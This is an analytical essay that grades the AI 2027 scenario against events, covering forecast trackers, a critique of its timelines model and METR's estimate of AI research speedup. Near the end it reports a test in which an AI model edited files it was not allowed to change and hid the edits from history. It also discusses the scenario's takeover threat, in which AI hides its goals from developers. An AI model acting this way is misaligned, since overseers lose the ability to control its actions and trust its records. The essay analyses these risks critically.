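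By then the scenario's worst errors were about people and governments. The largest was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, although the authors suspected they had picked a bad survey to measure it. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in a national effort in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports no sign of this. It also judges that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that the scenario gives its leading company.

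### Grades from other people

Kurzweil gave himself his 86%, but an early check of the AI 2027 scenario came from an outsider. *Checking in on AI-2027* put the world about one month behind the scenario in the autumn of 2025. Over six months, that is roughly 83% of the scenario's pace, which is more favorable than the authors' own grade a few months later.

The most systematic independent check of AI 2027 is *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The tracker's author combines the first three groups to get 27, or 51%. Counting only confirmed predictions and excluding the nine not yet testable gives 14 out of 44, or 32%.

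The tracker also isn't fully independent, because its author calibrates some grades against those of the AI Futures Project. The accompanying post describes most predictions about AI's abilities as running behind, which is odd because only four of the 53 predictions have that label. Some of the slow ones are presumably among the 13 labeled "emerging", which makes that category hard to interpret.

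FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* comes from forecasters who contributed to the original timeline forecast but were more skeptical than its main authors. In April 2026 they moved their own forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, and they were struck by how many events resembled the story. In the scenario, for example, an AI company sidelines employees who sympathize with AI safety. The update compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a judge later blocked. The two events have something in common, but many events would match the scenario if the comparison can be this loose.

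Whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, counts as early or late depends on which passage of the scenario it is compared with. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an ability that came from general training in coding and reasoning. The tracker matched this to Agent-2, a model that appears in the scenario in early 2027, and graded the ability as arriving about a year early. FutureSearch matched it to a passage about Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. A fair grader would have to decide in advance which real events count as fulfilling each passage.

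### The model behind the date

The choice of 2027 was based partly on a separate mathematical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do the work of the best engineers faster and more cheaply. In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model in detail and found serious faults.

The model used time horizons, which the nonprofit evaluator METR measures. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. In one version of the model, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

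4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, about a month and a half of full-time work. But 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the total time stays below 45 months. On this curve, AI becomes able to handle tasks of any length, even a million years, in less than four years.

The starting point therefore hardly matters. If AI could at first only manage 15-nanosecond tasks, it would need about 36 more doublings to reach the same 256 hours, but these would add only 15 months. One reader ran the simulation with that absurd starting point, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

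A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but titotal found little evidence for this one. The original model also fixed the 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty. The forecasters gave the curve about a 40% chance of being right, so it had a large effect on the result.

The authors accepted several of the criticisms, paid titotal $500 and, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, credited the critique with helping them build a replacement model. They also found an error in a graph they had shared. In February, the real time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the model. A grader could therefore judge the forecast badly wrong or almost perfect from the same data, depending on which curve they used.

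The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

A scenario can be fairly close on pace even if its model is faulty, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a driver expects to travel 200 km at 100 km/h, but the trip is really 120 km and traffic keeps the car to 60 km/h. The driver arrives after two hours as planned, but would be wrong about almost any other trip. Much of *AI 2027*'s early success also didn't depend on its model, because existing trends were enough to predict products and revenue for 2025. The model mattered most for later events, which nobody could grade yet.

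### METR's estimate and the new forecasts

The authors have changed their forecasts several times since publication. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. The table gives median dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The last row covers a harder milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

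| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Between August and November, Lifland went from expecting the easier milestone in 2030 to expecting the harder one in 2027, mainly because of a METR report. METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

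Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded on November 10 that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's figures if separate causes multiply, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. A 1.7-fold speedup would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, the same authors had scored this acceleration at 17% of the predicted pace, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025.

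They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

Their replacement model had also failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The original model had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers, and the replacement seems to have underestimated how quickly that help would grow.

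METR's central estimate is also uncertain. According to Lorica, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Applying the same 80% to that last figure gives:

1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3

Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative.

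In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings, but later had second thoughts. METR ruled out one explanation for the faster progress, that the computing power used to train models had grown faster, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. In one model, if this experimental computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. This explanation is quite plausible, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power.

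Tadepalli also distrusts polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI used a better question when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes their work only about 1.3 times as fast. These answers are a reason to doubt the highest figures, although they come from a different company and so don't refute the estimate for Anthropic.

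In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecast had moved in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Forecasts that shift by years within one season should have wide error bars, whichever way the latest evidence points.

### What nobody has been able to grade

The graded predictions in *AI 2027* mostly cover 2025 and 2026, before the AI systems in the scenario turn against anyone. Graders have checked its predictions about products, benchmark scores, revenue and the pace of progress. They haven't been able to check whether a more capable AI would develop lasting goals of its own, hide them from its developers and take control.

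A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that some claims about alignment may stay ungraded until something goes wrong. The company in the scenario announces that an early model is "aligned" with its rules, and real companies make similar announcements, but nobody has a measurement of alignment comparable to a benchmark score.

Even the step from faster research to superintelligence is largely untested. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who expects progress to stall for lack of data in other fields has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

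Success on pace does give some support to a takeover forecast, because a takeover requires AI that is capable enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 40% chance that such AI will exist by 2035, and a 10% chance of a takeover if it does. The chance of a takeover through this route is 4%. If the graded record persuades the reader to raise the first figure to 60%, the total becomes:

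0.60 × 0.10 = 6%

The risk has risen by half, but the 10% hasn't changed. Someone who expects very capable AI to remain obedient would predict the same benchmark scores and revenue as someone who expects a revolt, so those results don't favor either view. Benchmarks can be weak evidence even about timing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can agree on future scores and still disagree about how close those scores bring AI to human abilities. It calls this disagreement a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

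A good record might also justify some trust in the authors on questions they haven't been tested on. But their clearest misses, in 2021 and 2026, were about how the public and governments would react. The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on such reactions at nearly every step, from the committee's vote to officials' trust in Agent-5.

FutureSearch describes a recent test in which Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it wasn't supposed to change, then hid the edits from the files' history. This behavior is more likely if capable models tend to deceive people, so it should raise the 10% somewhat. But Agent-4 pursues the same unintended goals for months, across many copies and tasks, while a model might hide an edit just to finish its current task. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether a model that conceals something in one task works toward the same end in unrelated tasks.
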